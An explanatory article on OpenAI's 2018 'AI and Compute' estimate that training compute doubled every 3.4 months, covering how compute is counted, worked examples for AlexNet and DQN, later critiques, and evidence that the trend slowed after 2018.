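# OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" analysis and its theory that more computing power brings AI progress

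## Training compute and the argument OpenAI built on it

Compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to train or run an AI model and, loosely, the hardware that performs it. On 16 May 2018 OpenAI, the research organisation that later made ChatGPT, published *AI and compute*, which estimated that the compute behind the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI's leaders made this growth part of a larger argument. They held that more compute improves AI fairly predictably, so anyone who wants to build the most capable systems has to raise a great deal of money for computers. OpenAI put versions of this argument to donors and legislators in 2018 and to investors in 2019. In January 2020 its researchers expressed the link between compute and progress mathematically, as a curve showing how a language model's errors shrink as compute grows.

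### A network small enough to count

These systems are artificial neural networks, chains of simple calculations that turn input numbers into output numbers. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations.

Suppose a network has to estimate the price of a house from its floor area (1, in hundreds of square metres) and its number of bathrooms (2). It has two intermediate units, each of which multiplies the two inputs by two parameters of its own and adds the products. With parameters 0.5 and 0.25, one unit gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. With parameters 1 and 0.5, the other gives 2. An output unit then treats these two results in the same way: with parameters 1 and 0.5 it gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, or $200,000. (Practical networks also put each intermediate result through a small extra step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Here both results are positive,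 so the step would change nothing.)

The house sold for $300,000, so the estimate of 2 is too low by 1. Training reduces such errors. The computer works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each of the six parameters would affect the squared error. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the parameters become 0.52, 0.29, 1.01, 0.52, 1.02 and 0.54. The estimate for the house rises to about 2.23, and the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.59. A training run is the whole process of fitting one model this way, usually over many examples and steps.

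All of this is multiplication and addition, and the network's design determines how many operations are needed. To make one estimate, the computer uses each of the six parameters in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 12 operations. Working backwards takes roughly twice as many operations as making the estimate, because the computer has to calculate an adjustment for every parameter and also pass the error back to the earlier units. OpenAI used the same rule in its own counts, multiplying by 2 for the addition and the multiplication, then by 3 for the forward and backward passes. The house network therefore needs about 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 operations per example, or about 360 million to go through a million houses ten times.

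The same calculation applies to DQN, a research system from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. By OpenAI's count, the network's first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 × 3 parameters each, and applies every filter at 20 × 20 positions in the picture. The computer therefore uses each of the layer's 3,072 parameters 400 times per picture, which takes 1.23 million multiplications, each with an addition. Two further layers bring the total to about 2.55 million per picture. Training took 5 million updates with 32 examples in each, so the whole run took about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations.

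Many chips can share such a run because much of the arithmetic can happen in any order. Neither of the two intermediate units in the house network depends on the other's result, so two chips could calculate them at the same time. Alternatively, each chip can hold a full copy of the network and process different houses. The chips then average their adjustments and apply the same change to every copy before the next round. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work well because they carry out large numbers of simple operations at once.

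Splitting training among more chips helps only up to a point, because each round needs the parameters from the last, the chips lose time exchanging results, and averaging over more examples improves each step less and less. OpenAI reported that these diminishing returns held back large runs between 2014 and 2016, until researchers found ways around them, including much larger batches of examples and faster connections between chips. It considered the use of more chips in parallel, and the willingness to pay for them, the main cause of the growth in training compute, ahead of better chips.

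### Units and curves

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or one multiplication. For large training runs, OpenAI used a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, which OpenAI rounded to 10²⁰. The unit measures a total amount of computation, as the kilowatt-hour measures a total amount of energy. Ten machines that each sustain a petaflop per second complete one petaflop/s-day in 2.4 hours. DQN's training run used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, which one of these machines could complete in a little over two seconds.

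A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If compute starts at C₀ and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it is C₀ × 2^(t/T). On an ordinary graph, this curve is hard to read because it stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. In logarithms, the formula is log C = log C₀ + t × (log 2)/T. The logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the curve becomes a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter.

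A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and researchers measure its performance by its loss. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. If the model assigned that token a probability of 25%, the loss on it is 1.39; at 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

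A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss L and compute C it has the form L = a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b × log C, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and b is how steeply it falls.

The table shows both kinds of curve with invented numbers. Compute grows tenfold a year, and loss follows a power law with b = 0.1.

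| Year | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Logarithm of compute | Loss | Logarithm of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.602 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.18 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 2.52 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.302 |

The logarithms of compute and loss both change in equal steps, so they plot as a straight line, which anyone who trusts the pattern can extend to predict later losses. The loss falls by about 0.8 in the first year, 0.65 in the second and 0.5 in the third, while each improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last. Halving the loss takes about a thousand times the compute. Such a power law makes progress predictable but very expensive, and the curve doesn't show whether that progress is worth the money.

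### OpenAI in 2018

In early 2018 OpenAI was a small nonprofit funded almost entirely by donations. Jack Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described it to a congressional subcommittee as a non-profit research company. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that donors supplied all but $110 of its $33.2 million revenue in 2017, and $49.9 million of about $50 million in 2018. OpenAI employed 113 people during 2018, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces that year's tax return. Its projects included training a robot hand to handle objects. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, the co-founder told Congress in June about two others, a system for the ten-player video game Dota and a language model trained on a collection of books. Cloud computing cost OpenAI $7.9 million in 2017, about a quarter of its spending,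 according to EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia.

### The argument in four claims

"Compute-centric theory" is a convenient name for the argument that OpenAI's leaders made in these years. It is a reconstruction. The pieces come from a technical post, testimony to Congress, a charter and announcements to donors and investors, and OpenAI wrote each of them for its own purpose. Put together, they make four claims:

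1. The compute in the largest training runs grows fast.
2. Performance improves predictably with compute.
3. The improvement is worth its cost.
4. An organisation that seeks artificial general intelligence (AGI) must therefore raise capital for compute.

By AGI OpenAI means, in its 2018 Charter, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's measurements covered the growth up to 2017. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that past trends could not show how long it would last. Brockman went further a month later, telling Congress that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, that it was tracking over 45 start-ups building new AI computers, and that there was room for substantial increases every year for at least five years. The growth came mostly from people's willingness to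 buy and connect more chips, so it partly reflects spending decisions, and a company that raises money because it believes in the trend helps to keep it going.

There was much less evidence in 2018 for the link between compute and performance. OpenAI wrote that within many current domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but its graph plotted compute over time and did not show performance. Brockman could point to results that had improved over the same years, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, which rose from 75% in 2011 to about 98% in 2017. Methods also changed in those years, so comparing the two trends does not show how much of the gain came from compute. The 2020 work on language models was a far more direct test because it varied compute and measured the resulting loss.

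OpenAI said what it expected from AGI but did not estimate what a given amount of compute would earn, so it did not show whether the improvement was worth its cost. Brockman imagined a technology that could produce the value of "100 Microsofts or more", but he was arguing that the returns should not all go to a small group, and the figure was not a case for buying computers. OpenAI (2019) made the financial argument in March 2019, when it announced a new company that could take outside investment. If it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI did not know whether the coming growth in compute, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI or whether AGI would need a further breakthrough. A very large prize can justify a large outlay even at poor odds, but nobody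 could calculate the odds.

OpenAI wrote about its need for capital from early 2018 onwards, and the sums grew. In February OpenAI (2018) welcomed new donors and said that it was broadening its base of funders to pay for more people and more compute. The Charter refers to "substantial resources". By March 2019 OpenAI was planning to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. In an account published during a lawsuit with its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) dates its change of mind about capital to early 2017, more than a year before the compute analysis came out. The founders' emails from 2017 are relevant evidence. If the date is right, the analysis supported a conclusion that the founders had already reached. OpenAI was still linking compute to capital in February 2026, when *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, although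 by then the stated purpose was to meet demand for its products.

OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and it estimated that compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. At constant prices, a developer that started with a $5 million machine would need one costing about $50 million after a year and about $500 million after two. Cheaper chips and longer runs would make the increase smaller, but a nonprofit with $50 million a year in donations still could not have kept up with the trend for long.

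In 2018 OpenAI named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, data and compute. It focused on compute because compute is unusually easy to measure, which is not evidence that compute matters most. It also warned that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms, and it listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the 2017 paper "Attention is all you need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. OpenAI put the paper's training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. In 2019 OpenAI again credited "algorithmic innovations" alongside computational power.

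Better algorithms complicate the case for raising capital. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, a poorer laboratory can catch up with last year's leader. But the richer laboratory can move ahead again by using the method on its larger machines, if it still works at that scale.

Data is different because compute can sometimes produce it. Brockman gave the example of a simulated robot, which yields as much training data as the available computers can generate. OpenAI's Dota system played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. No such simulator existed for text in 2018, and the language model Brockman described learned from books that people had written.

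## How the 2018 analysis measured training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the May 2018 analysis for OpenAI. They wanted a number that would track how powerful the best AI systems were, so they estimated how many operations went into training a single model. They chose this measure over the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre because a large stock of chips helps a model only if the chips can work on it together.

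OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication equally, regardless of its numerical precision. Chips can often do low-precision arithmetic faster, so some of the growth may reflect lower-precision operations. Amodei and Hernandez tried to estimate how many operations the chips actually performed, which is always below their theoretical maximum. They ignored ensembles, in which several trained networks combine their answers.

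### Fifteen results

The graph in the post shows 15 results from 2012 to 2017. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. One of the earliest is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a major contest in September 2012. The latest three are game-playing programs: OpenAI's program for one-on-one matches of Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. Most of the others recognise images or speech, or translate text.

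Because OpenAI looked for heavy users of compute, the graph tracks the projects that used the most and shows little about ordinary research. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, growth in the largest projects is weak evidence about future progress. OpenAI also needed documentation to include a run, so the graph omits any large runs that companies had not described. OpenAI thought that runs on AlphaGo Zero's scale might already be happening inside commercial products.

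OpenAI's quantitative analysis left out the important results that had needed little compute, such as the transformer paper of June 2017. The transformer used about as much compute as a 2014 translation system that appears on the main graph. AlphaGo Zero, published four months later, used about 20,000 times more than the transformer. A sample chosen for influence alone would have included both.

### Two ways of counting

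For most of the papers, Amodei and Hernandez could count operations directly. They worked out how many operations the network needs for one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition, to process one image. Its training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images. With the same factors of 2 and 3 as for the house network, the sum is:

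1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

OpenAI gives the total as 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The small difference probably comes from rounding in the inputs.

When a paper did not describe the network fully enough, they estimated compute from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, partly because they wait for data, so the calculation also needs a utilisation rate, the fraction of the maximum that they achieve. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors, based on its own experience. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each rated at 0.00158 petaflops per second:

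2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflops per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounds this to 0.0058. The two answers for AlexNet differ by about 7%. For the analysis as a whole, OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3, and it checked most of its figures with the researchers who built the systems.

It published calculations for 11 of the 15 results. All figures in the table are in petaflop/s-days.

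| Result | Task | Operation count | Hardware estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | Image recognition | – | 0.0021 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | Image recognition | – | 0.0062 |
| DQN | Atari games | 0.000027 | – |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
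| ResNets | Image recognition | 0.117 | – |
| Neural Machine Translation | Translation | – | 79 |
| Xception | Image recognition | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

Five results have both kinds of estimate, and in each case the larger is at most about one and a half times the smaller. That is closer than OpenAI promised, but the agreement depends on knowing the utilisation rate. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 50% for DeepSpeech2 instead of their usual 33%, perhaps because Amodei was the first author of the DeepSpeech2 paper. At 33%, the hardware estimate would have been about 0.16 petaflop/s-days, roughly half the operation count.

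The translation system from 2016 is the least certain entry in the table. It trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, which comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days at 33% utilisation. However, the version in Google's product used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by √(10 × 100), or about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could be from about 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days.

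OpenAI counted Neural Architecture Search as one result, but it is hard to call it a single model, because a computer trained 12,800 candidate networks in search of a good design. OpenAI's published calculations also leave out GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, and all three game-playing systems from 2017, so the last year of the trend is the hardest part for an outsider to check.

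### From fifteen points to 3.4 months

OpenAI reported that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing this by the two estimates for AlexNet gives an increase of about 320,000-fold or 340,000-fold, both consistent with OpenAI's figure.

The 3.4-month doubling time also fits the dates. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which would take about 62 months at that rate. AlexNet won its contest in September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero was published 61 months later, in October 2017.

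Errors in the two estimates would not change the doubling time very much. If OpenAI had estimated AlexNet's compute at a third of the true figure and AlphaGo Zero's at three times the true figure, the real increase would be about 33,000-fold, or 15 doublings, with a doubling time of about 4.1 months. If both errors went the other way, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

OpenAI took its figure from a line of best fit through all 15 points, so the choice of points also matters. The usual method, least squares, finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Squaring gives a lot of weight to points far from the line, and points near either end of the period can affect its slope the most. DQN is an odd member of a group chosen for heavy compute, since it came out more than a year after AlexNet and used only about one two-hundredth as much. A very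 low early point like DQN makes the line steeper, as does a very high late point like AlphaGo Zero.

A rough calculation shows how much these two points matter. It covers the 11 results in the table plus AlphaGo Zero, using the operation count where there is one and the month each paper first appeared as the date of its result.

| Results included | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.2 |
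| Without DQN | 3.6 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.6 |
| Without either | 4.1 |

By comparison, the uncertainty about Google's translation system has little effect on the doubling time across all 12 results. Using 25 or 250 petaflop/s-days instead of 79 changes it by less than a tenth of a month.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time on a larger sample in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They fitted a line to 31 systems from the same period, September 2012 to December 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's estimate falls within that interval, but the interval is too wide to support precision to a tenth of a month.

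Sevilla and colleagues also suspected that the data contained two trends. From late 2015, a few companies spent far more on individual projects than earlier growth suggested, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs. When the researchers separated seven such systems, compute in the other 24 doubled every 4.5 months. Fitting a single line to both groups makes the jump in spending look like part of steady growth. The researchers were unsure where to divide the groups, but they cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting systems, because outliers are likely to dominate the result.

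OpenAI later changed two numbers in the post's opening sentence, including the doubling time, which went from 3.5 months to 3.4. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (AI Impacts, 2018) quoted the original sentence a day after the post's publication. It also reproduced the original graph, whose caption gave the fitted value as 3.43 months. The change to 3.4 therefore needed no new data and only brought the opening sentence closer to the caption.

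OpenAI also changed the doubling time it gave for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. It first gave 18 months and later two years, which is about the figure Sevilla and colleagues use for transistor density. Over roughly five and a half years, doubling every 18 months gives a 12-fold increase, and doubling every two years gives a 7-fold increase. The correction made the growth in AI training compute look even more unusual beside ordinary progress in chips, although the estimate for AI had barely changed.

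### Why the runs grew

OpenAI thought that spending on more chips had mattered more than better chips, but the post did not divide the 300,000-fold increase between them. Hernandez gave a rough split in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023). He attributed about 40,000-fold (about 15 doublings) to higher spending and 8-fold (three doublings) to cheaper computation from Moore's law. Multiplied together, these make 320,000.

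OpenAI described the growth in four periods. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, each capable of at most 1 to 2 trillion operations per second, and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion operations per second, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Between these two periods, the number of chips rose roughly tenfold and the speed of each chip about fivefold.

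In 2016 and 2017 researchers found kinds of training that divide more easily among many machines. One is architecture search, because the candidate networks can train separately. Another is expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero used. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its network would choose alone, then trained the network on the results. Many machines can play the training games at once. Specialised chips for neural networks, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), also helped. OpenAI noted that the new methods had raised the limits on training compute "at least for some applications". Board games suit these methods particularly well because a computer can generate as many games as it has time to play. AlphaGo Zero was therefore not necessarily a guide to how fast other kinds of training could grow.

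In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez credited AlexNet with starting the growth around 2012. AlexNet beat image-recognition systems that experts had assembled by hand, and suggested that neural networks would have commercial uses. Earlier learning systems had not performed well enough for people to keep raising their investment. Researchers could also quickly move to AI the many chips available in cloud data centres and gaming computers, whereas training new researchers took years.

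Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the analysis did not make clear whether compute mattered more than data or algorithms. It did show that compute was measurable and worth some attention. A researcher who knows how much compute went into a system can begin to ask whether it is better because of its scale or for some other reason.

### The case for continued growth

OpenAI gave reasons to think the trend could continue for several more years. Many start-ups were designing AI chips, and some claimed their chips would deliver substantially more operations per watt within one or two years. Engineers might be able to reconfigure existing hardware to do the same work more cheaply. Researchers could also combine methods of parallel training. For example, if an architecture search can train 100 networks at once and each network can use 100 chips, the search can use 10,000 chips.

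"AI and Compute" also argued that spending on training could keep growing. The hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, and each run cost much less because the machines could be reused. Most neural-network computing went into running finished models, so companies with many chips for that purpose could use some of them for training. OpenAI estimated the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that absolute limits were still far away.

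If training compute grew tenfold a year and prices stayed constant, the cost of a training run would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little more than five years. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip, but it did not estimate when either limit would be reached.

Two months after the post, Carey estimated how long the trend could last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Allowing for falling chip prices, he expected the cost of the largest experiment to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A private company that could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could follow the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could follow it for five or six years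 if it spent 1% of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that cut the cost of computing a further thousandfold would add three or four years. Carey meant these as upper limits, and thought the trend could easily stop sooner if the research proved less useful than people hoped. By his reckoning, Brockman's five-year forecast to Congress was bold.

OpenAI also argued that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities", and that people should begin work on safety and malicious use immediately. Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily support the opposite expectation, that progress might soon slow down. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If the compute behind that improvement had grown faster than they realised, then each increase in compute had produced less progress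 than they had thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Garfinkel noted that when spending on research rises quickly in other fields, such as drug development, observers usually take it as a bad sign.

Garfinkel's argument does not show that progress was about to slow. More compute might bring small gains for a while and then suddenly make a system useful, and he accepted that there could be good reasons to treat AI differently from other fields. But a graph that leaves out performance can't show which view is right, and the more optimistic reading needs separate evidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will produce something valuable.

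### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 four other OpenAI researchers, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, extended the graph back to 1959 by adding about ten older results. The earliest was the perceptron, a simple early neural network. Others included NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; the backgammon program TD-Gammon; and LeNet-5, which recognised handwritten characters.

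OpenAI found that compute in these older results had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Around 2012, the doubling time fell to 3.4 months, which raised yearly growth from about 1.4-fold to about 11.5-fold. Hao (2019) based the headline of an *MIT Technology Review* article, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*, on the ratio of 24 months to 3.4 months.

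The older estimates are much less certain. Computers varied more in design, and many papers left out hardware details, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. For the later results, it aimed to be within a factor of 2 to 3. Where possible, its researchers wrote working versions of the old systems and had software count the operations. They also published a version of the graph with error bars.

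The length of the period makes up for much of this uncertainty. Compute that doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012 would have doubled about 26 times, growing around 100 million-fold. A tenfold error in the estimate at one end would add or remove only 3.3 doublings, which would keep the doubling time between about 1.8 and 2.3 years. Sevilla and colleagues later found a similar doubling time of about 21 months, using 19 systems from 1952 to 2010.

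The researchers thought the trend probably reflected both the limits on how much compute those results could use and people's willingness to spend on larger experiments, but they cautioned that the data alone could not support a strong conclusion. They also noticed that the field's booms and "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little visible effect on the compute figures. However, they counted only systems that learn from data, so the graph leaves out expert systems, which follow rules written by people and attracted much of the investment in earlier decades.

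The addendum ended by recommending that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of research were becoming too expensive for universities. OpenAI was "very uncertain" about the future of the trend, but found it difficult to be confident that the rapid growth would stop.

OpenAI described the modern era as running from 2012 "to now", but its most recent data point was still AlphaZero, from December 2017. Hao noticed that the graph left out several prominent later systems, including Google's language model BERT, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar and OpenAI's own GPT-2.

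## Whether the 3.4-month doubling continued after 2018

The largest run on OpenAI's graph was AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came out 31 months later, in May 2020. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about nine times in between, and the largest run of May 2020 would have used:

1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1,030,000 petaflop/s-days

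GPT-3, published in 2020, used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, a run at that time would have used about 280 times as much. GPT-3 was among the largest runs published by then, but it used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

This test is harsh, because AlphaGo Zero was far above OpenAI's line of best fit. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that a run in spring 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on the line. At the same growth rate, the line was at about ten times GPT-3's compute when GPT-3 came out. Compute therefore fell short of the trend whether it is projected from AlphaGo Zero or from the line of best fit, though the size of the shortfall differs greatly.

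### How long anyone could pay for it

A 3.4-month doubling time multiplies the compute used in the largest run by about 11.5 each year. In 2018 Carey assumed that the compute a dollar buys would rise tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or only 1.2- to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, spending on the largest run would have to rise 6.5- to 9.5-fold every year for the trend to continue.

Carey's starting cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero was a rough guess. DeepMind's head had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. The final run would also have cost about $35 million at public cloud prices, and Carey guessed that Google's own cost was a tenth of that. He assumed that a company could spend up to $20 billion and the US government up to $200 billion. From these limits, he estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years, with the upper end also assuming cheaper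 specialised chips.

His footnotes mistakenly have costs rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His own assumptions give about 1.05 to 1.3 years, so the limits should come a few months sooner. Either way, a company would have run out of money in 2021 or 2022.

The trend ended long before that. If it had continued, the largest experiment of May 2020 would have cost $1 billion to $3 billion on Carey's assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, and Lyzhov gives $5 million to $12 million. Carey was right to call his dates upper limits, but developers were spending far less than they could afford when growth slowed, so the spending limits he calculated can't explain the slowdown.

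In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeated the exercise, extending the 3.4-month trend and comparing its cost with US gross domestic product (GDP), which they assumed would grow by 3% a year. By June 2026, at constant chip prices, one training run would cost more than annual US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Cheaper chips delay the date so little because each doubling of compute per dollar offsets only 3.4 months of growth in compute.

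Lohn and Musser also asked whether enough chips would exist to sustain the trend. They estimated, probably too generously, that 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year, lasted three years and could each sustain 163 trillion operations per second. By the end of 2025, a single model that kept to the trend would have needed all of those chips for three years. An error of a factor of ten in their chip count would move that date by only a year.

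Under their assumptions, that limit is about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that Sevilla co-founded, is xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the limit. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated global capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, a small fraction of US output.

CSET was therefore right that the 3.4-month pace could not last, and it suspected that the slowdown had already begun. GPT-3 was below the trend. Nvidia had published a plan for training a trillion-parameter model with 42,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, but if that model had appeared in October 2021, it would have been about a year behind the trend. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than stop, and thought future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

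Training compute still increased massively. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The affordability argument only rules out the 3.4-month doubling continuing past a certain date. Slower growth can continue for much longer and still lead to enormous training runs.

### Less progress per unit of compute

A rough calculation supports Garfinkel's 2018 argument that fast growth in compute could be bad news. If the compute used in AI training had only kept up with Moore's law, it would have doubled about 2.5 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's figures, it doubled about 18 times. AI improved by the same amount in either case, so if compute was the main cause, each doubling produced only about a seventh as much progress as someone who assumed Moore's law would have believed.

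Garfinkel considered whether someone could defend the optimistic reading by arguing that AI needs roughly the computing power of a human brain. They would have to estimate the threshold without using the trend, show that developers could reach it before growth ended, and show that reaching it would be nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. Even then, OpenAI's data would mainly make the predicted date earlier, perhaps five years away instead of ten.

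Carey had tried to estimate such a threshold. His median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain through 18 years of childhood was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the 3.4-month trend would have reached within 3.5 years. Grok 4 came close after seven years, at about 5.8 million. But the estimates he drew on ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, so a training run close to the median shows little.

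Garfinkel also expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed, but the evidence so far is against him. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks an index that combines scores on many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering. Among models without such reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Progress on this index sped up even though training compute was growing much more slowly than in OpenAI's 2018 estimate. But reasoning models also use new training methods and more compute per answer, so the index can't show how much progress extra training compute brings, which was the subject of Garfinkel's argument.

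### Measuring the growth again

Lyzhov added several large training runs from 2018 onwards to OpenAI's graph and found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times between 2015 and 2018. A run large enough to stay on the trend line would have cost an estimated $200 million to $1.5 billion.

An earlier estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, would have kept the trend roughly on track. It put the training run at 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days. Lyzhov thought that many of the 600 were older versions that had stopped learning and served only as opponents. Lyzhov instead counted 12 agents training for 44 days, for a total of 2 × 10²³. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with circuit boards, and cut the figure to 6 × 10²², one-fortieth of the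 first estimate.

Sevilla and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 123 notable systems and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. They then examined why their result differed from OpenAI's. Their "large-scale" systems are the few that used far more compute than others at the time, such as AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
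|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| | Without large-scale | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2–7.8 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| | Without large-scale | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1–6.0 |
| | Large-scale only | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |
| | Without large-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 5.0–6.8 |

Sample size has little effect on the estimated doubling time. Over OpenAI's period, using twice as many systems lengthens it only from 3.4 to 3.7 months. Removing the large-scale systems lengthens it to 4.5 months, and extending the period to 2022 lengthens it to 5.7 months with or without those systems.

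The doubling time for the whole decade, 5.7 months, is longer than the doubling times for all systems in each half, 3.7 and 4.5 months. This happens because the lines fitted to the two halves don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the later line starts about 20 times lower. OpenAI's period happened to end with a group of very large game-playing runs, while the later sample begins with many ordinary ones. Compute also varies enormously between systems published in the same month, so a slope fitted to four or five years is unreliable. The fit to the whole decade has the narrowest interval and deserves the most weight.

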